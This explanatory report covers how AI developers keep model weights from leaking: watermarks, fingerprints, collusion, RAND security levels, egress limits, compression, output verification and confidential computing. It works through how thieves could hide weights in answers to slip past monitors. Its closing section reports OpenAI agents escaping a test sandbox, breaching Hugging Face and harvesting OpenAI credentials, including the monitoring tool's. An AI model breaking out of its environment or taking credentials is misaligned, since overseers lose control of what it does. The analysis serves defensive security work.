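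Choosing the answers is hard because unmarked models will also give an answer that is too natural, while training a model to give one that is too strange damages the model. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, chose answers in between. They ranked the possible next tokens by probability, skipped the most likely ones that together made up 80%, and picked one of the next three at random. This produces a sensible answer that the original model gave only 1.4% of the time on average.

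Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 of these prompts in a Llama model with 8 billion weights without significantly reducing its quality. In another test, they planted 8,192, and over 60% still worked after they fine-tuned the model on the Alpaca examples. They call the prompts fingerprints, although the prompts act as a forensic watermark when each recipient gets a different set.

Large numbers help to prevent false alarms. If the developer sends M prompts and m of the answers match, the chance that an unmarked model would do as well is at most

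exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

where k is the number of tokens from which the developer picked each answer, here three. Six matches out of ten give a limit of 24%, which is no basis for an accusation. Sixty out of 100, the same proportion, give less than one in a million.

The developer also needs new prompts for each case, because once it reveals a prompt as proof, other companies running the model can block that prompt.

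### When recipients compare their copies

Two recipients can find where their marks differ by comparing their files, because the marks are the only difference between the files. If the marks were plain ten-bit numbers, the two could then frame an innocent recipient. For example, recipients 3 (binary 011, ignoring the leading zeros) and 5 (binary 101) would see that two bits differ. They could then build a copy marked 001 or 111, which would point to recipient 1 or 7.

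*Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) similarly shows, in experiments with sound recordings, that several people can produce a code that belongs to somebody else by averaging only their own marked copies. The study doesn't cover model weights, but *BlackCATT* (2026), which deals with AI models, also warns that standard ways of embedding marks are inherently vulnerable to recipients who work together.

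The usual defence is a Tardos code, a longer, random code named after the mathematician Gábor Tardos. The developer picks the values at each position at random, using secret odds that vary by position. Colluders can't recognise the positions where their copies agree, so those positions pass unchanged into the combined copy. If the code is long enough, the combined copy resembles the colluders' codes more closely than chance could explain.

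Liu and colleagues used such a code and tested it by averaging the weights of several marked copies. If two licensees have the values 2 and 3 at some position, the average contains both adapters at half strength, which the developer can measure if it has the weights. The developer then looks for the group of licensees whose codes would produce that mixture. The table shows the largest group in which it correctly identified every member in every trial:

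| Positions in the code | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 | 64 | 16 | 8 |

Eight positions with four possible values each give 65,536 codes (16 bits). That is enough to assign each of 10,000 licensees a unique code, but not enough to reliably trace even two who cooperate. When several groups could have produced the same average, the method identifies no one as a leaker, which is sensible given what happened with the sound recordings.

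Secret prompts need a similar defence, because colluders can run several copies and refuse to answer any question on which the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues gave each prompt to a random selection of the copies, so that any small group of colluders would share some prompts without knowing which. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three colluders, the researchers nearly always identified at least one colluder once each copy had about 500 prompts.

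Larger groups are much harder to catch. With K colluders, the number of prompts needed grows in the worst case in proportion to 2^K × K^(K+1). That factor is 32 for two colluders, 648 for three and 16,384 for four. Nasery and colleagues don't expect this to matter much in practice, since K colluders have to run K models to answer each question. This is a good argument about a business that wants to make money from the model, but a weaker one about someone who only wants to leak it, because they could average the copies once and post the result.

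In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich and Salem (2024) give every pair of copies at least two prompts in common. With two per pair, N copies require N(N − 1) prompts, or 999,000 for 1,000 recipients. Each copy would contain about 2,000 prompts, well below the number that Nasery and colleagues planted in one model.

### Fingerprints show where a model came from

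A model fingerprint is a trait that a model passes on to the models people make from it. Every recipient's copy has the same fingerprint, so it can show that a suspect model descends from the developer's but not who leaked the weights. *ZK-Trace* (2026) likewise treats proving ownership and identifying a recipient as separate abilities.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a fingerprint that developers don't have to add. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, whose order depends on the random numbers used to start training. Fine-tuning changes the units but not their order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the two are in the same position. They nearly always are in related models, but the pairing is random in separately trained models.

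Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with about 7 billion weights each. The test found all 69 related pairs, including one in which the later model had trained on a further 750 billion tokens. For every related pair, the probability of such a close match by chance was too small for the computer to represent. Developers can also choose how often the test gives false alarms. If they accept only matches that would occur by chance at most 1% of the time, they will wrongly link about 1% of unrelated pairs.

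Someone can hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues made a second test that accounts for shuffling. It still identified a related model after they had retrained one of its layers from scratch, though it can't give an exact probability of error.

Both tests need the weights, but *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests a model from its text alone, by looking for traces of the order in which the original model saw its training data. This is expensive because it requires either collecting a lot of text from the suspect model or training several more models. A developer can also plant a fingerprint. *EverTracer* (2025) trains the model on some ordinary text, which is harder to filter out than a strange secret phrase, and later checks whether the suspect model has memorized it.

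Merged models are still hard to trace. Casper and colleagues write that current methods mostly assume a single parent and can't measure how much each of several parents contributed, which is the question about Anything V3. They also found no mention of tracing methods in the technical reports of the popular open-weight models they examined. Developers may use such methods without reporting them, and a secret mark is harder to remove.

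### What did miqu's watermark prove?

Miqu shows the difference between a fingerprint and a watermark. Zhu and colleagues compared it with Meta's Llama 2 and found overwhelming evidence that the two are related. They found no link between Llama 2 and two other models with the same architecture. The comparison independently confirms Arthur Mensch's statement that Mistral started from Meta's weights, but it provides no evidence about who leaked the model.

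Mistral has not explained how it watermarked the leaked copy. A mark shared by every customer's copy could only show that the model was Mistral's, while a different mark in each could show whose copy had leaked. VentureBeat quotes Mensch as saying that Mistral had distributed the old model "quite openly", so there may have been a fair number of copies to tell apart.

Even a perfect mark can show only which copy leaked, not who leaked it, and the same is true of the download link in the LLaMA torrent. Mensch blamed an employee rather than an intruder, so Mistral probably had other evidence, such as access records or an admission.

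Outsiders also have to trust the developer when it says whose code a leaked copy carries. The developer knows every customer's code, so it could put one in a copy and blame that customer. It could address this suspicion by giving an independent party a hash of the list of codes and recipients before sending out any copies. Mistral is not known to have done so.

It is hard to tell whether watermarks deter leaks. Miqu leaked despite its watermark, but the employee who leaked it may not have known about the mark, and nobody can count the people who decided against leaking a marked model. A mark can deter only people who know it exists and expect consequences, and Mistral's good-humoured response is unlikely to have made many people expect any. Marks may also make recipients guard their copies more carefully, since they would get the blame if their copy were stolen.

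Deterrence would have to be strong to make a large gated release safe. If marks halved each recipient's chance of leaking the weights from 0.1% to 0.05%, the chance of a leak among 1,000 recipients would fall from 63% to 39%. Sending the weights to only 100 people would reduce that chance to 10%, even without marks.

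## How are weights kept from leaving a developer's servers?

Developers protect the weights on their servers by restricting who can read them, capping how much data the servers can send out, and making the hardware harder to spy on. These measures protect only the copies a developer holds, so they would not have stopped the leaks of LLaMA or miqu.

### Five security levels

RAND's 2024 report, which defined the security levels SL1 to SL5, is the usual starting point. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and then listed 38 ways to steal weights. They included a method if they found a real case of its use or if several experts vouched for cases that are still secret. They also included some newer attacks on AI systems that most of the experts who commented thought likely. The list ranges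 from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribery, tampered equipment and military takeover.

The experts scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. RAND generally put each defence in the lowest security level designed to stop attackers who could use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for the two most capable classes, which consist mainly of states, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them.

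| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, access logs, two-step login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, physical login keys, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the developer's own staff | A few central copies, restricted interfaces, approval by two people |
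| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | Output limits built into hardware, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | An isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, because a thief needs only one open route, such as an unlocked data centre or a forgotten backup, however good the software security is. The definition of SL5 is more cautious than the others, requiring only a plausible claim that the system would stop most such operations. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet build such a system.

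The levels rest on expert judgement, not trials against real attackers. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the higher levels. Some thought SL3's measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Public cases can't settle the disagreement, because many of the national security experts said most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The levels are therefore more useful for finding gaps in a developer's defences than for certifying that its weights are safe.

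RAND made minor corrections to the report in June 2024. In July 2026 it published a companion study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The study applies the same approach to the know-how behind AI models and lists 44 ways to steal it. It leaves the levels for weights unchanged.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Developers have to guard every extra copy of the weights. At SL2, they keep the weights off laptops and search their own networks for stray copies. At SL3, they keep the weights in a few central stores, and researchers can't make their own copies. This prevents leaks through forgotten copies or badly configured storage, like the Microsoft storage account that Wiz found open to the public. It doesn't stop someone who has permission to use the central copies from leaking them.

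RAND also suggests limiting how many people have access. At SL3, at most 100 people may run their own programs on the weights with limited output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless developers drastically cut the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others called such cuts unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

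As with gated releases, the risk of a leak rises with the number of people who have access. If each employee with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights or losing control of their account, cutting their number from 1,000 to 20 lowers the chance of at least one failure from 63% to 2%. But a developer may have hundreds of researchers who need to experiment with its best model, so it can cut access this far only if most of them can work without reading the weights.

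A developer can also require two people to approve a sensitive action. At SL3, this applies to changes to any code that protects the weights. Copying the full weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, and each approval covers a fixed number of copies. One bribed employee or one stolen password is then not enough to steal the weights. This might have helped at Fireworks AI, where an intruder used internal credentials, although the company hasn't explained exactly how they reached its customers' models.

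Two-person approval fails if the second person approves without looking or if the system lets people bypass the check. RAND warns about emergency options that let a programmer force a change through. Two dishonest employees can also approve each other's requests.

Developers monitor the people who still have access to the weights. They can record every use in a log that nobody can edit, have software flag unusual traffic, and have staff read a sample of it. They can also plant decoys that no honest employee has a reason to open. An insider-risk programme adds training and a way for colleagues to report concerns, and at SL4 it includes occasional tests of employees' integrity.

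Monitoring gives a thief less time and may deter employees who know about it, but it rarely makes theft impossible. It works poorly against someone whose job involves moving large amounts of data. For example, if an employee is authorised to send the weights to a customer, the log looks the same whether or not the customer later leaks them.

### Using the weights without reading them

Most researchers need to run or retrain a model but don't need to see its weights. RAND describes three ways to give them this limited access at SL3.

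One way to keep weights on the servers is to offer only a few functions that the security team has checked. One function might accept text and return the model's answer. For retraining, another could return the results from the model's last layer, and a third could send corrections back through the layers. The team has to consider what happens when somebody calls a function millions of times, because a short program could fetch all the weights through a function that returns one at a time.

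Alternatively, researchers can run any program on a server that limits its output. At 400 KB an hour, one of the limits in the report, a server can send out about 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35% of a 1 TB model. The report also suggests that each approved researcher could have 1 GB of output a month, with a maximum of 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take 1 TB this way. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or about five weeks if the weights could be compressed sixteenfold. Individual quotas therefore protect well against one insider but need an overall limit too. RAND gives the example of 1% of the model's size a year.

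Researchers who need complete freedom to work with the weights can do so in a guarded room, on computers with no outside connections. Nobody may bring electronic devices in or out, so researchers can leave only with what they remember or write on paper. This setup is expensive and hard to provide for a large research team.

All three arrangements stop an authorised employee from simply copying the files. They also make research harder, because much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights. None of them stops a thief who takes over the server behind the interface, or someone who distils the model from its ordinary answers.

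### Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit makes use of the size of the weights. If a thief has to send them out over the network, the time needed is

days = size of the model ÷ (compression factor × unnoticed outflow per day)

Copying a 2 TB model off a developer's servers at 1 GB a day takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. If the thief can compress it sixteenfold, it takes 125 days.

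A slow theft gives the developer more chances to notice. If p is the chance of detection each day and T is the number of days, the thief finishes undetected with probability

(1 − p)^T

With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, the thief has a 14% chance of completing the 2,000-day theft and an 88% chance of completing the 125-day theft. If better monitoring raises the daily chance of detection to 1%, the chance of completing the 125-day theft falls to 28%. An egress limit is therefore much more useful to a developer that also monitors the traffic.

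The limit is easy to set for a research server that has little reason to send anything out, but much harder for a public chatbot. Brown and colleagues considered a model with 1.8 trillion weights, which take up 3.6 TB at 16 bits each. They assumed 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or about 3 TB a day in total. A limit just high enough for this traffic would let the entire model out in little more than a day if nobody checked what the traffic contained.

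If the developer does check that outgoing data looks like normal answers, a thief who has taken over the server has to hide the weights inside answers to accounts they control. Brown and colleagues assumed that the thief could use up to 200,000 accounts and fill up to a tenth of each answer with hidden data. Their formula then gives these times:

| What each user receives per day | Weights not compressed | Weights compressed 32-fold |
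|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| All of this and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of this and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

These figures are rough and based on assumptions that favour the thief, and the video case describes a possible future service. But they show that the type of output can matter more than compression. A developer can keep the traffic small by running its language model on separate servers from those that produce pictures and speech, so that the servers holding the language model's weights need to send out only text.

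The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and hardly affected legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. Based on the arithmetic, each group could be right about a different kind of server. A strict limit causes little disruption on a machine that stores weights or runs experiments, but a service that sends video to millions of people needs a high limit.

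Egress limits slow down anyone who sends weights over the network, whether an intruder or an employee. They don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and they protect small models poorly. At a limit of 1 GB a day, someone could copy out the first Stable Diffusion's 4 GB file in four days.

### How far can a thief compress the weights?

Companies usually quantise a model so that it runs quickly, which limits how much they can shrink it. A thief can shrink it further by accepting a damaged copy and repairing it later. To test how much further, Brown and colleagues replaced small groups of weights with the closest entries in a shared table, then retrained the restored model to recover lost performance. They used two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2 models and measured the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

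| Model | Bits per weight | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost very little accuracy at 1.15 bits per weight, while AQLM, a leading conventional method, left it no better than guessing at that size. The retraining that repaired the compressed model used 1 billion tokens of text, compared with 7 trillion in the original training. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same retraining, so the compressed file must have kept most of what the original model had learned.

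Brown and colleagues describe this result as sixteenfold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold. At that rate, copying out the 2 TB model in the earlier example would take 144 days instead of 125. The larger Qwen2 model did much worse, losing 22 points at elevenfold compression. It was retrained on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller model, so more retraining might have helped.

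The paper also raises the possibility of compression by a factor of 100 or more. The main evidence is a test on Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3, which the researchers compressed 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, while keeping the restored weights close to the originals. They did not fully test whether the restored model still worked. If it did, and a 2 TB model could be compressed as much and still work, stealing that model would take less than two weeks. That figure is not established, but a developer can't safely ignore it when choosing an egress limit.

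RAND had already advised developers to assume that the effective size of their weights is at least ten times smaller than the files. The Qwen2-1.5B result suggests that developers should allow for at least a factor of ten. A thief would still have to compress the weights on the developer's machines without anyone noticing, and the formula for the time leaves out this extra work.

Brown and colleagues tried to make theft harder by training a model whose weights had fewer patterns for compression to exploit. This made the compressed file only 3% to 10% larger, so a theft that would have taken 125 days would take at most 138.

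They also studied a server that regularly rearranges its weights without changing its answers. Pieces stolen on different days then don't fit together unless the thief converts them to a common form. The researchers did this with one layer and got it working inside another model after only tens of training steps. Rebuilding a whole model appeared to be much harder, so the method may delay a thief, but they didn't show by how much. They preferred a forensic watermark, which adds little overhead but helps only after the theft.

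### Checking answers against a trusted copy

A developer can look for data hidden in its model's answers by running the model again with the same question and random seed, which should produce almost exactly the same answer. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, so the developer can compare the two answers for differences.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against an intruder who fully controls the server that generates the answers. The developer logs every question, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server recomputes a random sample and flags any token that the real model would have been very unlikely to choose.

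The match is never perfect, because computers round numbers and different chips may add them in a different order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks. In the researchers' experiments, this affected about 2% of tokens, and a thief could hide data among these harmless differences. If the check accepts two choices at one position in 50, a 1,000-token answer can carry only about 20 hidden bits. Data can therefore still leak, but the thief must either send it very slowly or risk detection.

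The researchers tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 questions from real chatbot conversations. For the largest model, they calculated that a thief would have to use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity to carry information to pass the check, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower. If a service sends out 1 TB a day, the minimum time to steal a 1 TB model rises from about one day to more than 200 days.

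Rinberg and colleagues assumed that the weights couldn't be compressed. If a thief could compress them fourteenfold, the theft would take about two weeks instead of 200 days. That is still far longer than a couple of hours, and it assumes that the thief can use every answer the service sends. A thief who controls only a small share of the accounts would need much longer.

The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. For every million honest tokens checked, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100. The security team couldn't investigate each one, so it would have to look for repeated alarms from the same user or machine.

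Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it, because the trusted server can process the whole text at once instead of producing it token by token. The researchers estimate that this uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently. The server also has to check only a sample of the answers. If a service sends 500 million messages a day and 1% of them contain hidden data, a random sample of 0.02% would include about 1,000 of those messages. Even checking 1% of all answers, at a quarter of the computing needed to write them, would raise the developer's computing bill by only 0.25%.

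The defence depends on several conditions:

- The intruder hasn't compromised the trusted server or the log.
- The intruder can't predict which answers the developer will check.
- Every answer that leaves the data centre belongs to a recorded question.
- The weights have no other way out.

The trusted server also needs its own copy of the weights, which the developer has to protect at least as well as the other copies. An intruder who doesn't mind being caught could also send the weights out from thousands of servers at once, perhaps finishing before anyone reacts. An egress limit is the better defence against that.

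This check stops intruders from sending weights out in altered answers. It doesn't detect distillation, because distillation uses genuine answers. It also doesn't prevent leaks by employees who copy the weights from another machine or by customers who have been given them.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing, which lets customers run weights they can't read, can also protect the weights on a developer's own or rented servers. It normally prevents even a machine's administrators from reading the weights while they are in use. Ordinary encryption doesn't protect weights in use, because the machine has to decrypt them to compute with them. With confidential computing, the developer's key server releases the decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software.

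This prevents the cloud company's staff and other customers from simply reading the weights, which matters to any developer that rents computers. It also protects against an intruder who has taken over the software that manages the machine. The approved program remains a weak point, because the hardware will protect it even if it contains a flaw or includes a function that returns the weights.

The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was a sensible next step, although the technology wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank ways of improving AI security, and confidential computing came fourth in importance. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, and they disclose that some of the recommendations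 could benefit those companies. This conflict of interest is less worrying for the ranking of confidential computing, because it mainly concerns security tests, audits and the monitoring of AI agents.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that confidential computing slows a model's responses by roughly 10% to 20%. Every machine that handles the weights also has to support it, which is difficult for a service that runs on different types of chip. Current Nvidia systems encrypt data travelling between the processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory. They control which programs can read that memory, but someone who could probe the chip directly might still find the weights unencrypted.

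Researchers have also broken some of the underlying protections. In October 2025, a team from Belgium and Britain published Battering RAM, an attack that used a $50 device placed between the processor and its memory to defeat safeguards on Intel and AMD servers. Later that month, American researchers published TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the secret keys these servers use to prove what they are running. Someone with those keys could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and the researchers showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protection for GPUs. A developer's key server might then send the decryption key to a machine whose contents anybody could read.

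Both attacks require physical access to the server, which Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to withstand. Developers therefore still need a guarded data centre, and the technology protects less against the people who work there than its name suggests. StackWarp, which German researchers published in January 2026, let someone who controlled the host computer interfere with protected programs on AMD processors without physical access. AMD issued a fix. Developers can install updates against this kind of attack, but a flaw in the design of the memory is much harder to repair.

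### Scrambling the weights in memory

The software that runs a model normally places its weights in large, continuous blocks of memory and reads them in a predictable order. This is fast, but it lets someone who copies the raw memory work out where each layer begins and rebuild the model. Jain and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which researchers reconstructed a model from data travelling between a computer's processor and its GPU, or read the GPU's memory from a neighbouring machine.

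Their program, CloakLM, makes such copies harder to use. It limits how much data an outsider can capture on its way to the GPU, shuffles the weights within and between layers, and scatters them across the GPU's physical memory. The model's own software has a map for finding the weights, but a thief without the map gets them in scrambled pieces.

CloakLM needs no special hardware and works with PyTorch and with vLLM, a common program for running models. Jain and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models ran almost as fast with CloakLM as without it in their tests. If outside tests confirm this, CloakLM would be cheaper to run than confidential computing. A developer could also use both. Scrambled memory would be especially helpful where the GPU's memory isn't encrypted.

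The protection is weaker than encryption, since all the weights are still there. The researchers say they want to make theft harder, not impossible. CloakLM is meant to protect against attackers who see only raw memory or data in transit, such as another customer of the same cloud company or a technician with a probe. An intruder who takes over the operating system can read the map and put the weights back in order. CloakLM also doesn't stop an employee with permission to use the original files, who has no need to look at the GPU's memory.

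### Cutting the connection

At SL5, developers keep every copy that isn't serving customers on a network with no connection to the outside world. Guards and supervisors watch everyone who enters, and strict rules prevent even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. These measures prevent theft of those copies over the internet and make most insider theft much harder. They also prevent engineers from connecting an outside device to fix an urgent fault.

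RAND's higher security levels include several independent layers of security, so that one mistake doesn't expose the weights: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all the layers failing would be 1% at SL3, 0.01% at SL4 and one in 100 million at SL5. But real failures are often related. For example, if one administrator can switch off four layers, a thief can get past all four by recruiting that person.

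The copies used to answer customers' questions have to stay connected, and protecting them is the hardest part of SL5. RAND recommends developing a sealed device that stores the weights and runs the model but has no function for releasing the weights. Banks already use similar devices for encryption keys, though keys are tiny and need far less computing power. A tamper-proof module of this kind ranked eighth in importance in the survey by Gekker and colleagues.

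According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and national security are helping to write a technical plan and standard for SL5. Parts of an SL5 system could take years to build, so a developer will probably be too late if it waits until it has a model that a state would put its best efforts into stealing.

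At SL3, RAND also expects any supplier that could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer, and it allows no outside service to access the weights. A developer that sends its model to cloud partners before a launch, as Meta probably did with Llama 3.1, can't meet the second condition, and its weights could leak through whichever partner has the weakest security.

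## How well are the leading developers' weights protected now?

The leading developers can probably stop most criminals from stealing their weights, but none publicly claims that it could stop a determined state. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Several had serious security failures in 2026, though there is no public evidence that anyone copied the weights of a leading closed model.

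### What the companies claim

| Developer | Attackers it claims to stop | Attackers it excludes or doesn't name | Measures it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminal groups, corporate spies, most insiders, untargeted state hacking | States that single it out, a few groups with state-level resources, sophisticated insiders | Egress limits, approval by several people, temporary access |
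| OpenAI | Names none | Names none | Encryption, approval by several people, access logs, restricted egress, staff screening |
| Google DeepMind | Depends on the model: RAND's SL2 to SL4 | The most capable states' top-priority operations (SL5) | Controls roughly in line with each RAND level |
| Meta | Hackers in general | Names none | Access for a small number of experts to the riskiest models |
| xAI | Motivated attackers without state backing | States | Few details |

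The last three rows come from frameworks that Google DeepMind published in September 2025, Meta in February 2025 and xAI in August 2025. Meta wrote its framework when it still gave away its best models. It promised to protect its riskiest models from theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable, a qualification that makes the promise hard to break. Google DeepMind's levels are recommendations for models that reach certain abilities, so they don't show how well it protects any model today.

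Anthropic has published the most about whom it is defending against. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it adopted as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic described the security half of ASL-3 as protection against "non-state threat actors".

Eight days before that release, Anthropic narrowed the standard, which had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but sophisticated insiders include employees who already have, or can request, continuing access to the systems that process the weights, and these employees are the best placed to leak a model.

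Anthropic's plans from October 2024 restrict its own staff's access to model weights. Under these plans, an employee who wants access must give a reason, use a physical login device and get a colleague's approval, and the access is temporary. The plans also include planting fake weights as decoys and searching the company's offices for listening devices. Anthropic described the plans as non-binding, but had already carried out many of them.

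Anthropic rewrote its policy on catastrophic risks in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to protecting its own weights at ASL-3 or stronger. It recommends roughly SL4 for any developer whose models could dramatically speed up AI research, or could significantly help attackers, such as a team with expert support and moderate resources, create new biological or chemical weapons.

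Anthropic promises "moonshot" security research projects, which it had launched by April, and central logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for threats. It doesn't promise to reach SL4 on its own. Its recommendations for the industry also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. So Anthropic thinks developers will eventually need to stop the insiders it left out of ASL-3, but it has not committed to a date.

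### OpenAI's requirements for GPT-6 Astra

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI says its general protections include encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requiring several people to approve access, and limiting how fast staff can query a model's parameters. It also says programs that run its models can send little data out by default. OpenAI doesn't identify the attackers these measures should stop, so outsiders can't tell what would count as failure.

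On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A Critical model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards for such models during development, not just at release. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, had pointed out that the company had not yet specified those safeguards. OpenAI therefore had to settle many of the details after it had the model.

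In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company set these requirements:

- isolated environments for testing the model
- restricted access to networks and tools
- stronger protection and encryption of the weights
- more monitoring of what the model does

OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't yet comply. When the company released the model on 3 September, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed encrypted checkpoints and tighter access controls among the new safeguards. OpenAI had already said in May that it encrypted unreleased weights, and it hasn't explained what changed. Perhaps the earlier encryption didn't cover every checkpoint, or too many people and programs could reach the keys. Even complete encryption wouldn't stop an intruder who took over an account or program that is allowed to decrypt the weights.

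Most of OpenAI's effort went into dangers other than theft of the weights. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) names malicious customers and the model acting without permission as the two ways Astra could cause severe harm, and doesn't list theft. Yet a thief could remove Astra's refusals and run it without OpenAI's monitoring, so theft would defeat the safeguards against both dangers.

### What have outsiders checked?

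OpenAI has two common security credentials, ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits. ISO 27001 certification shows that a company has a proper system for managing security risks, and a SOC 2 Type II audit shows that its controls worked over a period of months. These credentials are useful evidence that a company isn't careless, but they don't show that it could stop a particular class of attacker, which is what RAND's levels measure. No outside body is known to have publicly certified any of the five developers at one of those levels.

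OpenAI and Anthropic also hire outsiders to attack their systems, but the results mostly stay private. This secrecy is reasonable, since a full report would help real attackers, but it means the public learns only that a test took place.

Anthropic's new policy requires at least one outside review of a risk report when the report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and may publicly disagree with the company. However, they review a written argument, and the policy doesn't require them to test whether someone could steal the weights. A separate review, about once a year, covers only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

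### Did the security failures of 2026 reach any weights?

| Incident in 2026 | What outsiders or AI agents reached | Were weights involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March | Source code that Anthropic published by mistake | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Use of the model through a contractor's permissions | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Servers, credentials, internal data and private code | No public evidence |
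| OpenAI's agents inside OpenAI, July | Stored secrets and part of the company's cloud | No public evidence |
| Fireworks AI, October | Customers' data and incomplete models | Yes, but it is unclear whether anyone copied them |
| Flaw in OpenAI's service, October | Records of a model's reasoning | No |

The July incidents are the most important evidence about a leading developer's security. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced, when the models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

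Hugging Face stores private models for many developers, so an intruder with this much access might have been able to copy some. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published within days of the attack, reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, but that doesn't rule out copying of private ones. It was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data.

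The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they used a recently disclosed flaw to take control of a Linux machine underneath their test environment, then moved from there to other systems. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud. On the same day another OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

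The incident was not a weight leak, and the agents were trying to complete their tests rather than steal models. But they gained the kind of access a weight thief would want, at a company with encryption, access logs and regular outside audits. This is good evidence that those measures had gaps. It is weak evidence about whether the weights had enough protection of their own, because the part of the cloud that the agents controlled may not have held any weights, and copying them may have required further keys or approvals.

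OpenAI's response to earlier warnings is also worrying. Its monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. The earlier calculation of a thief's chances assumed that detecting a theft would end it, but detection doesn't protect the weights if nobody acts on it.

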